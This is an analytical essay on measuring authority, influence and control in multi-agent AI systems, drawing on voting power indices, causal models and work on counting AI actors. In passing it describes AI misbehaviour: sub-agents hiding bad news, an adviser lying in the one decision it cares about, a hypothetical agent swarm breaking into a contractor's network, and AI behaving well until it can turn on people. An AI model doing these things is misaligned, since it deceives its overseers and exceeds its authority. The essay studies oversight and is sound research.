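In Codex, each sub-agent has the same permissions and needs the same approvals as the assistant that starts it, so each scores 0.764 in Ask mode, and the assistant's own score doesn't change. The stated job of OpenCode's Explore sub-agent is to look through code, but it scored 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator had only the main agent's power to read things, and it scored 0.115.

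Gemini's optional AI reviewer divides authority between itself and the assistant. When Chen and colleagues switched the reviewer on in Yolo mode, where the program rarely asks the user for permission, the assistant's score fell from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scored 0.450. The system could still achieve the same 552 outcomes, but the assistant could now achieve only 11 of them on its own.

A safety rule that only required more agents would treat these changes alike. Replication may even increase the danger, because several agents could then each cause the harm alone.

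However, one agent can direct another that has the same score. The assistant in Codex decides when to start a sub-agent and what to tell it to do, yet both score 0.764. Chen and colleagues normally treat starting or instructing an agent as preparation, and count only the participants needed for the operation itself. An orchestrator with 20 sub-agents could therefore have the same score as each of them. A cap on Principal Authority would limit how much each agent could do, but it wouldn't stop one agent from directing all the others.

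### Power in voting

People measured power by who is needed for an outcome long before AI agents existed. Suppose that three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The largest shareholder can pass it with either of the others, but those two together have only 50 votes. By this measure, the shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with 1 vote.

Voting theorists call a member a *swing* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, set out two standard indices based on this idea. With n voters, the Banzhaf index of voter k is

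Bz(k) = (number of winning coalitions in which k is a swing) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

It is the probability that k's vote decides the result if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. For the shareholders, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

The Shapley–Shubik index instead imagines the voters joining a coalition one at a time. As *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) explains, it is the probability that k is decisive if every order is equally likely. Here being decisive means turning a losing coalition into a winning one. The formula is

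Sh(k) = Σ (n − t)! (t − 1)! / n!

where the sum covers the winning coalitions in which k is a swing, and t is the number of members in each. For the shareholders, this gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, so they divide a fixed amount of power among the voters. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid this. If one agent can delete a database alone and a second agent gains the same ability, the first agent's score on an index of this kind would fall from 1 to 1/2. Its Principal Authority stays at 1, and the second agent's is also 1. That seems right for a safety limit, because the first agent can still delete the database alone.

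Lloyd Shapley and Xingwei Hu extended the idea from votes to organisations. For each member, their model lists the groups that the member must obey, called boss sets, and the groups whose consent is enough to let the member act, called approval sets. Let P(j, k) be the Shapley–Shubik index of member k in decisions about what member j does. The organisation's authority distribution, π, assigns each member a share of authority such that

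π(k) = Σ π(j) P(j, k)

where the sum covers all members j. In words, a member has authority to the extent that it has power over members who themselves have authority. Suppose an owner commands a manager, the manager commands a worker, and nobody commands the owner. The manager has full power over the worker, but the worker has no authority to pass up, and the owner has full power over the manager. The only solution gives the owner all the authority.

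Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On authority distributions in organizations*, also trace command through several steps, since the people a group commands can help it command others. Their measure of power therefore takes the chain of command into account. It would distinguish an orchestrator from its sub-agents if the sub-agents had to obey it.

### Why the summariser scores zero

In the summariser example, let the outcome be that the team chooses X. Any two workers can bring this about by voting for it, so the minimal sufficient coalitions are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each worker has a Principal Authority of 1/2, a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. S, which voting theorists would call a dummy, belongs to none of these coalitions and scores 0 on all three measures.

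Hu and Shapley's equation doesn't determine how much authority S has here. No worker has to obey S or get its approval, so each agent has full power over its own choices and none over anyone else's. Every possible distribution of authority then satisfies the equation, including one that gives S all the authority and one that gives S none.

All these measures count whose participation an outcome requires. They assume that the members of a coalition might want the outcome, but do not measure what made them want it. If A and B vote for X because S recommended it, their votes are still the ones needed. Adding outcomes such as "A votes for X" would not capture S's influence, because A can bring that about alone. Grabisch and Rusinowska describe their work on influence as starting one step earlier than the standard indices, before anyone votes.

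Rusinowska and de Swart (2007), in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, show that measuring power from votes, after people have influenced each other, can be misleading. In their example, a family accepts a proposal only if the mother and father both vote for it, and the child's vote doesn't count. The father always votes the way the mother is inclined to. An index based on votes rates the parents as equally powerful, since either can block a proposal. The Hoede–Bakker index starts instead from what each person is inclined to choose before anyone influences them. It takes the proportion of cases in which the group's decision matches a person's inclination and subtracts the proportion in which it doesn't, treating all combinations of inclinations as equally likely. The mother, whom Rusinowska and de Swart call a hidden dictator, scores 1, while the father and the child score 0.

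A defender of the outcome view could widen the definition of "bring about" to include persuasion. *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks* (2013) takes a similar approach. In its model, each participant joins once the influence of those who have already joined reaches that participant's threshold. A coalition wins if its influence eventually spreads to a required number of participants. If a recommendation from S were always enough to make each worker join, S would be a winning coalition by itself. But the workers in the example sometimes ignore S, so assuming that they always follow it would exaggerate its power.

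This extension loses much of the outcome view's appeal, because an inspector can learn from the rules that two votes are enough, but not how easily S persuades A.

Measures of network position can also give S some credit. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indices of decisive votes from measures of brokerage, which are higher for an actor who sits between others and can filter what passes. S would score well on brokerage if the inspector included the outside reports in the network. But a high score would show only that information passes through S, and the workers might ignore it.

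Still, the score of zero correctly reflects that S cannot get X adopted if two workers refuse, and that two workers can adopt X against its advice. This is reassuring if the workers are likely to resist a bad recommendation, but in the example they have little basis for resisting because they have no other information about the plans.

### Who chooses the outcomes

Any measure of power over outcomes also depends on which outcomes are listed. Chen and colleagues found that Full Access barely widened what Codex could do. This was because it made only two more of the 599 listed outcomes achievable: changing a password and activating membership of a user group. If the list had contained only those two, System Authority would have risen from 0 to 1. If it had contained only the 318 outcomes that the assistant could already achieve alone, switching to Full Access would have changed none of the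 scores.

Chen and colleagues weight all 599 outcomes equally. They describe this as a convention for comparing systems, not a claim that all outcomes are equally harmful. Someone writing a safety rule could choose other weights, but would have to defend them. A developer who wanted a good score could split harmless operations into many entries, so that one dangerous operation hardly affected the average.

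It would be better to regulate particular outcomes than the average number of participants an outcome needs. With Gemini's AI reviewer switched on in Default mode, the average achievable outcome needed 2.837 participants, but 11 outcomes still needed only one. The average would not be reassuring if one of those 11 were launching a missile. A sensible limit would name outcomes such as releasing a large payment or deploying new software, and require at least two participants for each. It would still miss harms that nobody had thought to list. A cap on command links is less exposed to this problem, since an inspector can count the links without predicting what agents will use them for.

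### A reviewer who always agrees

A rule that requires two participants must also define who counts as one. Chen and colleagues count every required reviewer, however careless or dependent on others. By their measure, Gemini's Yolo mode with an AI reviewer has more separation than its Default mode without one, even though the user has to approve 473 outcomes in Default mode and only 7 in Yolo mode.

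Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of Claude's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely.

A controlled study by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was arguing for making that check the default, and the testers might have been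 more careful on their own projects. Even so, it would be hard to treat most of these approvals as a second person's judgement.

Even if a reviewer always agrees, the right to refuse is worth keeping because the reviewer might become suspicious tomorrow, and then the agent could not proceed. One could argue that this right makes the reviewer a second participant, but the possibility of a future refusal is a poor reason to rely on the right today.

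Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter test, under which a second component does not create real separation if the first can manufacture every input the second will accept. An agent whose reviewer accepts everything can always do this, so by this test the reviewer does not count as a separate check and the agent can act alone. The human testers fall somewhere between a real check and no check, since about one in seven refused.

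An inspector could deal with this by planting dangerous requests and counting only reviewers who refuse enough of them. This would show whether a reviewer's answer depends on what the agent asks for, but a reviewer could pass without being independent, particularly if it is a copy of that agent.

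## The view that hierarchy is causal control of one agent by another

If S had recommended Y instead of X, most of the workers would probably have chosen Y. On the causal view, this dependence puts S above them. One agent influences another if the second would have acted differently had the first acted differently. Command links, passwords and votes matter only to the extent that they give an agent such influence.

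The best argument for this view is that it covers every channel of influence, from a direct order to an omission in a summary. A test of whether B's behaviour depends on A's works however the influence travels, whereas a list of forbidden channels would need an update whenever agents found another one. The view also explains why command seemed important. Few people would worry about an agent's right to give orders if no software enforced them and nobody obeyed them.

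### Power as a difference in probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them.

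Dahl measured the amount of power as

M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes a certain action, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In his example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98. If the professor only mentions the book, the chance stays at 1 per cent and M is 0. The same professor has a great deal of power or none, depending on the means.

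In the summariser example, each worker chooses X with probability 0.9 if S recommends X and 0.2 if S recommends Y, so S shifts each worker by 0.7. The earlier figures for the majority imply that the team chooses X with probability 0.972 in the first case and 1 − 0.896 = 0.104 in the second. S therefore shifts the team's decision by 0.868, more than it shifts any one worker, because a majority vote usually overrides the occasional worker who ignores S. Adding voters would increase S's control over the decision: with 11 workers who responded in the same way, the shift would be 0.988.

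M does not depend on what A intends. If a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably make his son go swimming instead, M is negative, and Dahl was willing to call this negative power. An agent can therefore have a large effect on others without getting anything it wants.

Dahl also denied that a single scale could rank everyone's power. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Nobody can say which of them had more power without first deciding that the two cases are comparable. A hierarchy limit in Dahl's terms would therefore have to name a response, such as approving a payment, and cap how far one agent can shift the probability of that response, rather than cap an agent's power in general.

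Dahl's definition handles some misleading organisation charts well. In one of his examples, top officials comply whenever a company's president announces a policy, but the head of the sales department has already proposed each new policy to him. Dahl required that A act before B responds and that some connection exist between them, so an investigator has to ask who acted first.

The definition is harder to apply to records of what people did. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by comparing how often the Senate passed measures each senator had voted for with how often it passed measures that senator had voted against. A senator who just guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank highest, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always followed a powerful colleague would also rank as high as that colleague. The recorded votes could not show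 what the Senate would have done if either senator had acted differently. Dahl avoided saying that power is a kind of causation because he wanted to stay out of the philosophical problems with causation. Later work on causal models gives an inspector a way to state the comparison between what happened and what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

### Setting a message by hand

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the example of a car with a human driver, a driving assistant and an obstacle detector. If the driver is distracted and there is an obstacle ahead, the detector sends a signal and the assistant brakes. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, leaving the other equations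 alone, to see what else changes. In this situation, fixing the signal's value at "no signal" shows that the signal mattered, because the assistant doesn't brake and the car crashes.

Interventions are necessary because two agents can behave alike without either affecting the other. Suppose S recommends plan X half the time and plan Y half the time. When worker A chooses X, worker B chooses X with probability 0.77, and when A chooses Y, B chooses X with probability 0.28. Dahl's formula would give A a power of 0.49 over B, although the two never communicate. Their choices are correlated because both respond to S's recommendations. If an experimenter sets A's choice, B chooses X with probability 0.55 whichever plan A is given, so A's effect on B is zero.

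The simplest causal measure of influence is the average effect of setting A's message:

E = P(B chooses X | do(message = X)) − P(B chooses X | do(message = Y))

The word "do" marks a value that somebody has set by hand. For S and any worker, E is 0.7 if the workers respond to a hand-set recommendation as they do to S's own. It could be lower if S and the workers favour the same plan for some other reason, such as being copies of one model. An inspector could measure E by replacing S's recommendation with the result of a coin toss. A hundred runs for each recommendation, which are easy to do in software, would usually be enough to estimate E for a worker to within about 0.1.

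The same calculation gives each worker some influence over the team. Intervening on A's vote changes the decision only if B and C disagree, which happens a quarter of the time, so A's effect is 0.25. S's effect is 0.868. The causal measure therefore reverses the ranking from counting coalitions, which gave each worker a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and S an index of 0.

An experiment still cannot settle every question about the past. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of question. Questions about association concern what tends to occur together, and questions about intervention concern what would happen if we changed something. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case we have already observed, and answering them requires more knowledge of how the system works.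 In the summariser example, a worker might sometimes do the opposite of whatever S says. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 don't determine how often this happens. They imply only that a worker would follow S's recommendation, whichever plan it named, in between 70 and 80 per cent of cases.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues combine these models with game theory. In their *causal games*, some variables are decisions, and each agent chooses a rule for its own decisions based on its payoffs. An intervention can come before or after the agents choose their rules. If an inspector secretly replaces S's message, the workers respond as usual. If the inspector tells them beforehand that a coin flip will determine the message, they can change how they respond.

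Comparing the two experiments could help explain S's influence. Workers who follow S for its information have no reason to follow a coin, so their response should drop towards zero once they know the message is random. If they keep following it because it arrives under S's title, they are deferring to S. The second experiment may also have no single answer, because a game can have several equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own). Hammond, Fox and colleagues therefore allow questions about what an intervention would do in every equilibrium.

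### Influence measured in bits

The average effect suits a choice between two options. When agents can do many things, researchers often measure how much A's action changes the whole range of probabilities for B's next action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k the influence score

c(k) = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

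where aₖ is what k did, aⱼ is what another agent j does next, and sⱼ is j's situation. The second distribution is what one would expect from j after averaging over everything k might have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The sum covers all the other agents. Averaged over many occasions, each term equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is the amount that one reveals about the other.

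If S recommends each plan half the time, a worker chooses X with probability 0.55 overall. The divergences for a single worker are then:

- If S recommends X: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) = 0.42 bits
- If S recommends Y: 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) = 0.37 bits

The average is about 0.40 bits. The most that any message could reveal about a choice between two plans is 1 bit.

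This measure has a serious flaw for a hierarchy limit, because it depends on how much S varies its messages. If S recommends X 99 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.02 bits. If S always recommends X, the average falls to zero and S appears to have no influence, although a recommendation of Y would still shift each worker by 0.7.

An inspector could avoid this by calculating the most information S's message could carry under any mix of recommendations. That maximum would be about 0.40 bits whatever S actually recommended. Research on *empowerment* uses similar measures for an agent's control over its own future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but leaves this to future work.

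Jaques and colleagues tried to increase influence because they wanted agents to learn to cooperate. They trained agents in two simple video games about collecting apples and gave some of them extra reward for affecting what others did. In one run, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, a second agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. In both games, groups trained with the extra reward eventually collected more than groups trained without it. So a high influence score can reflect a useful signal, and a cap on the score would have prohibited the behaviour that made these groups more successful.

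### Shifting leaders in a box-pushing team

For agents controlled by neural networks, an inspector with access to the networks can calculate sensitivity directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, did this for three simulated agents that had to push a box past obstacles to a target. Each agent chose its own moves, and nobody had appointed a leader. The network that chose agent i's action aᵢ took in the positions and velocities of its teammates. The gradient ∇ᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ/∂Oⱼ measures how strongly that action would respond to a small change in Oⱼ, the information about agent j. Each agent's dependency score is

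Dᵢ = Σⱼ ( |∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ| )

where the sum covers the other agents. An agent has a positive score if the others respond to it more than it responds to them, and the scores of the whole team add up to zero.

In the first task, Agent 1, which started closest to the box, had the highest score for steps 0 to 11, while the team pushed the box upwards. Agent 2 had the highest score for steps 12 to 37, as the team manoeuvred the box between two obstacles and turned left. Agent 1 then led again until the end. When the researchers moved the target to the right, Agent 3 led during the turn instead. When they repeated the training from six random starting points, Agent 1 led throughout the first task in three of the resulting teams, and the lead changed in the other three. Nothing in the team's settings recorded these changes, so an inspector would have identified Agent 1 as the leader at step 5 and Agent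 2 at step 20.

It is less clear that these leaders had authority in any ordinary sense. The procedure counts a team as hierarchical whenever one agent's score exceeds another's. Since the scores sum to zero, a team counts as flat only if every score is exactly zero, which will almost never happen. The agents might also respond to a teammate just to avoid bumping into it. A pedestrian who steps into the road strongly influences the nearest car without being in charge of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from a small team with a joint objective and may not carry over to agents with different or hidden aims.

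### Causes of a single decision

An investigator often wants to know who caused a particular outcome, which an average cannot reveal. Kerkhove and colleagues use a definition of *actual causation* by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in a version that Halpern later modified. A set of actions caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The actions and the outcome both happened.
- If the actions had been different, the outcome would not have happened, perhaps on the assumption that certain other facts stayed as they actually were.
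- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If the second condition holds without holding any other facts fixed, the set is a *but-for cause*. In the car example, the detector's signal and the assistant's braking are each but-for causes of avoiding a crash.

Suppose that in one run S recommends X, all three workers choose X, and each would have chosen Y if S had recommended it. S's recommendation is then a but-for cause of the team's decision. No single worker's vote is, because the other two votes would have been enough for X. Any two workers' votes together are a cause, since the team would have chosen Y if both had voted for it.

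Kerkhove and colleagues connect this definition to what groups could have prevented. They convert a causal model into a game and prove that if a group's actions caused an outcome, the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided that everyone else acted as the model prescribes. If the actions count as a cause only when other facts are held fixed, the game has to hold those facts fixed too.

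They also claim the reverse, that a group with such a strategy is a cause, but their proof doesn't check the third condition. A group could have a preventive strategy and still include a member it doesn't need. Their method also requires a model without chance or feedback loops, and it applies to one situation at a time. Most teams of language models involve chance, and their members reply to each other, so an investigator would have to simplify them a good deal.

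### When influence becomes control

All four measures can give a high score to an agent that isn't controlling any other agent. In one of the apple games, Jaques and colleagues got the best results by training the part of the network that chose messages on the influence bonus alone. That part was therefore rewarded for changing what other agents did, but not for any particular change. Control requires that A use its influence for some end, and measuring B's response gives little evidence of whether A does so.

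Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a way to test for such control in *Discovering Agents*, although they were asking which systems are agents, not which agents rank above others. They describe an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if somebody widened the pipe, but a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would start going left if the cheese moved there and the mouse had a chance to learn this. They suggest using such adaptation as a "test for goal-directed influence".

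To apply the test to S, an experimenter would change how the workers respond and let S discover the change. The workers might, for instance, start choosing Y when S recommends X, and X when S recommends Y. If S's goal is for the team to choose X, it should switch to recommending Y. The experimenter could also leave the workers alone and change which option the reports favour. The table shows what four kinds of summariser would do. It assumes that the reports favour X at first, so all four begin by recommending X.

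| Kind of summariser | Recommendation if the workers' responses reverse | Recommendation if the reports start to favour Y |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter, which names the plan the reports favour | X | Y |
| A helper, which wants the team to choose the better plan | Y | Y |
| A partisan, which wants the team to choose X | Y | X |
| A fixed message, which always recommends X | X | X |

Both experiments are needed. The first separates the helper and the partisan, which adapt their messages to steer the workers, from the other two. The second shows whether S steers the workers towards the plan that the evidence supports or towards one it prefers regardless of the evidence. In a normal run, all four could shift each worker by the same 0.7.

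A workable causal definition is that A controls B if A's messages have a large effect on B, A would change those messages if B responded differently, and both hold across a range of choices. The last requirement matters because S might steer the workers between two plans but have no effect on how much they spend. The tests assume that S doesn't recognise an experiment and behave differently during it.

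A fixed message can still be part of someone else's control. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but that its designers would have built it differently had they known. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, if a developer instructed S always to recommend X, S would fail the test of adaptation, but the developer might pass it. A hierarchy limit that applied only to the four agents would miss the developer's control.

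### Backups, unused powers and unspoken wishes

Suppose S recommends X and the workers follow the recommendation. A manager who also wants the team to choose X is watching, and says nothing. If S had recommended Y, the manager would have told the workers to choose X, and they would have responded just as they did to S. Changing S's recommendation would therefore have made no difference, so S's measured effect is zero even though the workers followed S.

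Under the definition of actual causation, S's recommendation can still be a cause of the workers' choice. The definition allows the investigator to keep the manager silent, as it actually was, and ask what would have happened if S had recommended Y. The workers would probably have chosen Y. For a hierarchy limit, the manager's position matters more, because S can influence the decision only as long as the manager approves. An inspector would find this dependence by setting S's message and the manager's message separately and together.

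The manager also holds power that it never uses, so a log of the team's messages would contain nothing from it. A defender of the causal view can reply that power concerns what would happen if the agent acted, so the inspector should make it act. In the Leiden experiment, 11 hierarchical teams had a Manager that never sent work back. Those runs could not show what a rejection would do, but an experimenter could have inserted one to find out.

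Deciding which actions to insert is difficult. Dahl's professor had no power over the student if he mentioned the book and almost complete power if he threatened to fail him. An agent that writes in ordinary language has far more options. The average effect of its messages might be small even if one message would get another agent to release a payment. A safety limit should therefore cap the largest effect. But an inspector can try only some of the messages, so the largest effect found is a lower bound on the true maximum.

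B may also obey A without receiving any message. Suppose a sub-agent has learned that its orchestrator dislikes bad news, so it leaves such news out of every report. Dahl's condition that A act first seems to exclude this case, and changing the orchestrator's current message would not change the reports. The best reply is to intervene earlier, on what the orchestrator wants or what the sub-agent believes it wants. If the reports changed as a result, the orchestrator's wishes influenced them.

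This reply could make almost any influence count as power. A shop stocks what its customers like, but individual customers don't control the shop. The test of adaptation helps distinguish control from mere influence. If the orchestrator would express different wishes to get different reports, it is using the sub-agent's eagerness to please. If it doesn't know that the sub-agent is censoring itself, it has influence but not control, and that influence may leave it worse off.

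### Several sufficient causes

Now suppose the team has two summarisers that both recommend X. Each worker chooses X with probability 0.9 if at least one summariser recommends it, and with probability 0.2 if neither does. Changing either recommendation alone has no effect. Testing one agent at a time would therefore reveal no influence from either summariser, although changing both recommendations would lower each worker's probability of choosing X by 0.7.

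The remedy is to intervene on groups as well as individuals. Halpern and Pearl's definition similarly counts A's and B's votes as a joint cause. But four agents form 15 possible groups, and 20 agents form more than a million, so an inspector of a large team would have to guess which groups to test. A pair's joint effect also doesn't show that its members are working together, since they may have read the same reports and independently reached the same conclusion.

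### The honest expert

The hardest case for the causal view is an adviser whose advice others follow because it is good. If S reads the reports carefully and always names the better plan, its effect on each worker is still 0.7. A cap on influence would penalise S for being reliable, and the team could comply by listening less to its only informed member.

Jaques and colleagues give a reason to worry less about influence through messages. In their games, the listener could ignore messages and learned only from its own reward. They argue that a message would therefore change the listener's behaviour only if it contained information that helped the listener earn more. They also found that agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn higher rewards.

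The argument is plausible when listeners can see how their choices turn out and learn from the results. It is weaker for the summariser's workers, who may never find out how the other plan would have gone. Even for listeners that do learn, it shows only that they benefit on average from following the adviser. If S is honest in nine decisions out of ten and gets its way by lying in the one it cares about, the workers may still do better by following S than by guessing.

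A defender of the causal view can answer that a hierarchy limit should apply to control, not influence. An honest reporter would pass the tests in the table, because it wouldn't change its recommendation to suit the workers' responses. The helper is a harder case because it does steer the workers, though towards the plan they would want if they had read the reports themselves. Many people would accept this from a doctor, and a limit could reasonably allow it too.

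But an honest S would still have a great deal of power if somebody changed its instructions, and the workers couldn't notice the change. So there is a case for limiting S's effect whatever its motives, and this doesn't require the workers to distrust it. Suppose the reports favour Y, and worker A reads them and votes for Y, while B and C respond to S as before. A false recommendation of X would then succeed only if both B and C chose X, which has a probability of 0.81. If B also read the reports and voted for Y, S couldn't get X adopted at all, and its honest advice would still be just as useful to C.

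## The view that separate actors must be counted first

Having a second worker read the reports is a safeguard only if that worker can catch mistakes the first one misses. If the two workers are copies of one model with the same instructions, a report that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so the second reading adds very little. This suggests that an inspector should work out how many separate actors there are before asking which of them ranks above the others.

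On this view, actors must be counted first because hierarchy is a relation between them. Someone who writes a to-do list in the morning and follows it in the afternoon isn't their own boss in any worrying sense. An orchestrator's instructions to its twenty sub-agents are more like that list if all twenty-one agents form a single actor, but they are orders if each agent is a separate actor. A measure of rank can't settle which description is right, because an inspector has to identify the actors before using it.

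The other measures depend on the count too. Suppose the three workers in the summariser example are copies whose choices always match, although none responds to the others.

| Measure | A, B and C as three actors | A, B and C as one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Actors needed to choose X | 2 | 1 |
| Principal Authority for choosing X | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Effect of changing one actor's choice on the team's decision | 0 | 1 |

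The zero is the most troubling entry. If an experimenter changes A's vote by hand, B and C still agree and outvote A. The same happens if the experimenter changes B's or C's vote instead, so every worker appears to have no influence on the decision, although a single model produces all three votes.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show in *How to Count AIs* how quickly counting gets difficult. In their hypothetical case, set in 2030, a user lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on GPT-7, send small Qwen agents to probe nearby routers, and coordinate with Alexa. Three months later the FBI calls because one of the agents got onto a defence contractor's network with a default password. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection. There might be eighteen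 Claude actors or one, and the Qwen agents might be actors or just appendages of the others.

### What could make two agents one

The simplest test is whether two agents run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But sameness comes in degrees. In his comment under Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson also listed nine ways in which two AIs can be related, roughly from most to least alike:

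1. They are identical bit for bit.
2. One is a later state of the other, with the same network and a memory updated by a new observation.
3. Their memories descend from a common earlier memory.
4. They have the same network but no memory in common.
5. Further training turned one network into the other.
6. Both networks grew out of a common ancestor through further training.
7. They have the same design and training environment, but training started from different random numbers.
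8. They have the same design but different training.
9. They have different designs.

Any of these pairs could run at the same time or at different times, on the same or different hardware. A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context and its parent's model is near the fourth step, while two agents branched from one conversation are at the third. Hobson doubted that the line between one AI and several marks a real division in nature. He compared drawing it to deciding which icy lumps in the solar system are planets, which requires choosing a criterion before counting.

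Agents could also be counted by shared memory. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a taxonomy by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposes that the individual we talk to is a thread, a sequence of running models in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. On this account, ten conversations with one model involve ten individuals, but a conversation that switches from a standard model to a reasoning model can still involve only one. Chalmers rejects the idea that the individual is the model itself. Individual chips are also poor candidates, since a conversation can move between chips and each chip can process many conversations. Chalmers is asking what sort of thing might have a mind, and a safety inspector needn't use the same unit. Still, his cases show that agents with the same weights can have separate histories, and that a single history can continue when the weights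 change.

Hobson also suggested two behavioural tests. Under the first, there is more than one AI if they have different final goals and treat each other as players in a game, for instance if one randomises its actions so that the other can't predict them. Under the second, there is more than one if two sets of computers would both keep pursuing goals after every cable between them was cut. The tests can give different results. Ten copies devoted to one goal would have no reason to outwit each other, which suggests one AI, but each could carry on alone, which suggests ten.

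### Whose goals, and whose responsibility

Counting AI agents by their owner is much simpler. Arbel and colleagues call this approach *thin identity*. It connects each AI's action to a human principal, the person or company the AI acts for. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thin identity identifies whom to sue, but it doesn't show whether one company's agents work together or pursue conflicting goals.

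Arbel and colleagues propose *thick identity*, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think the law will need such units to deter agents directly, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. A penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of whatever caused the harm.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two people. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one and punish both. The right count depends on what the twins want, since their bodies are the same in both cases.

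An inspector can't determine an AI's goals from its weights. Two agents may behave alike for different reasons, or behave differently in pursuit of the same goal. An agent may remain the same agent while its weights, instructions and memory are gradually replaced, and nobody has a rule for how much can change before it becomes a new one.

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid these puzzles with a new legal entity owned by people and run by AIs, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would attribute every action taken with these credentials to the A-corp, however many agents were behind it. A public registry would identify the human owners and let others check the credentials.

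They expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would give them only to agents it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Most survivors would act as coherent units and respond to fines as ordinary companies do.

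One objection is that this attributes human desires and fears to software. Arbel and colleagues reply that the agents need only behave as if they were pursuing goals, whatever they feel. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it acquire them. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's property, and that other A-corps would have reason to protect the legal order they profit from. They also address the worry that A-corps might end up owning much of the economy, replying that the gains from automation will go to somebody in any case and that governments could tax and regulate A-corps. The answer about confiscation is the least reassuring because it assumes that courts will remain stronger than the A-corps they try to punish.

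A hierarchy limit faces a more basic difficulty. An A-corp would count as one actor but have a manager with a master key at the top and agents with narrow permissions below. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals to match those of its managers in most cases, and say that lower-level agents may have other goals but less power to act on them. So an inspector who wants to know what the A-corp is trying to do must first find out who runs it. If shared goals determine the number of actors, and the chain of command determines which goals a group pursues, the inspector can't always finish counting actors before looking at the hierarchy.

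### Copies that choose alike

Counting by linked decisions seems to avoid this problem, because an inspector who doesn't know two agents' goals could still check whether they ever choose differently. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. In one of his examples, a coin toss determines whether a machine creates one copy of a person (heads) or two (tails). If there are two, they are in separate, identical rooms and can't communicate. Each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies are identical and face the same choice, they will both buy or both refuse.

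Suppose the copies spend all their winnings on a common cause. If the coupon costs £x, the policy of buying it has an expected gain of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

The gain after tails counts twice because both copies buy. They should therefore buy at any price below two-thirds of a pound. The copies can act together without sending messages or giving orders.

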